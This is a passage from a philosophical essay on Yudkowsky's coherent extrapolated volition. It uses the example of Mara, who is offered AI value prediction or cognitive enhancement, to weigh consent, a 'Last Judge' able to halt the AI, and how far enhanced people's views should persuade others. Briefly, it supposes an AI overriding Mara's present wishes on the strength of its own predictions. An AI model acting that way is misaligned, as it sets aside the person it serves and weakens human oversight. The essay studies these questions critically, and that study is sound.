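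Enhancement is better for consent than prediction, though not perfect. The present Mara agrees to the programme and the enhanced Mara agrees to the piano, but neither can agree to both with full understanding. With prediction, the enhanced Mara who would agree to the piano doesn't exist, and the AI hasn't asked the present Mara. Yudkowsky thinks that a human helper should normally stop if Fred has heard the argument and isn't persuaded, because people predict one another badly and are too fond of interfering. He gives an AI more latitude because granting a dangerous wish to someone who doesn't understand the danger can be as bad as murder. But Mara's fondness for football isn't dangerous, so this doesn't justify cancelling her quiz.

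A predicting AI could also answer the wrong question by predicting what the enhanced Mara would want for herself. It should predict what she would want for the present Mara, as ideal advisor theories recommend.

Prediction and enhancement can go wrong in different ways. If an AI acts on twenty predictions, each with a 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all twenty are right is about 12 per cent, assuming the errors are independent. But the present Mara would still have her own values and could object to the mistakes. If the AI instead creates the enhanced Mara and asks her, it doesn't need to predict her decision. However, if the programme has distorted her judgement, she may be unable to detect the distortion.

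Mara can take her upgrades in only one order, but an AI could predict the results of both orders and tell her that they lead to different lives. A sufficiently detailed model might itself be a person, though, and Yudkowsky treats this as an unsolved problem. He worries that restricting the AI to models that aren't conscious could bias its predictions.

Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge" who could stop the AI. The judge would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Yudkowsky thinks the programmers may switch off the AI before they finally let it run, but they mustn't keep adjusting it until it gives results they like. Arbital describes a risk in letting anyone look. If the ancient Greeks had built such an AI and seen its plans, they might have been horrified that the future contained no glorious deaths in combat. A judge could therefore block improvements she doesn't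 recognize, as well as mistakes.

Mara's own power to stop has the same weakness, but she can use it more than once. If she hates the piano, she can send it back and rejoin the quiz team. An enhanced person who has the power to stop may no longer want to use it.

Yudkowsky has become more cautious about CEV. In a note he added to the Arbital page in 2023, he wrote that people of present human intelligence probably shouldn't try to implement it, even if they had a long time to deliberate.

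A single person could combine the two methods more safely. The AI could predict where several upgrades would lead, tell Mara, and do nothing until she chose. If she was still interested, she could try a small, reversible upgrade. Yudkowsky worries that a CEV would harm people by arguing with them or showing them its reasoning, because they might stop thinking for themselves. That danger seems much smaller when the AI is only forecasting how one woman would come to feel about football and music.

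### What other people should accept

A year after accepting the programme, Mara tells her friends that they are wasting their evenings too. How seriously they should take her depends on how much they can check. If she shows one of them that his reasons for staying in a job he hates contradict one another, he can follow the argument himself, even though her intelligence helped her find it. If she says that a fugue has four voices where he hears clutter, he can ask other musicians.

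He has much less reason to believe her when she says that music matters more than friendship. He can't examine the experience that persuaded her, and if she had taken her upgrades in the other order, she would be telling him the opposite. Even if she is right about her own life, composing may not be good for someone who can't hear what she hears.

Agreement among many enhanced people would be better evidence than one person's conclusion. Suppose a hundred people started with different values, took different upgrades in different orders and all came to think that friendship matters less than art. Mara's friends ought to find that troubling. They should give the agreement much less weight if the same AI had guided all hundred, because the shared guidance could have produced it. Professional Go players who train with the same programs, for example, have come to play alike.

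Muehlhauser and Helm say their approach leaves open how much people's views would converge on reflection. Researchers could study part of this question without enhancing anyone, by randomly assigning people to reflect alone, with one shared AI, or with one of several AIs that favour different outlooks. Suppose that before reflecting, 55 per cent of people give the most common answer to a question about how to live. If this rises to 80 per cent with the shared AI but only to 58 per cent with the varied ones, most of the convergence in the shared-AI group probably comes from using the same AI.

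Mara's friends should be more willing to listen if she says that they are harming someone. Yudkowsky expects that people will one day look back on some ordinary practice of today as they now look back on slavery, and he suggests keeping chimpanzees in cages as one candidate. If the enhanced Mara said that this was a terrible wrong, her friends could stop visiting the zoo while they looked into her reasons. They would lose very little if she was mistaken, but if she was right and they waited until they were convinced, the chimpanzees would be harmed in the meantime.
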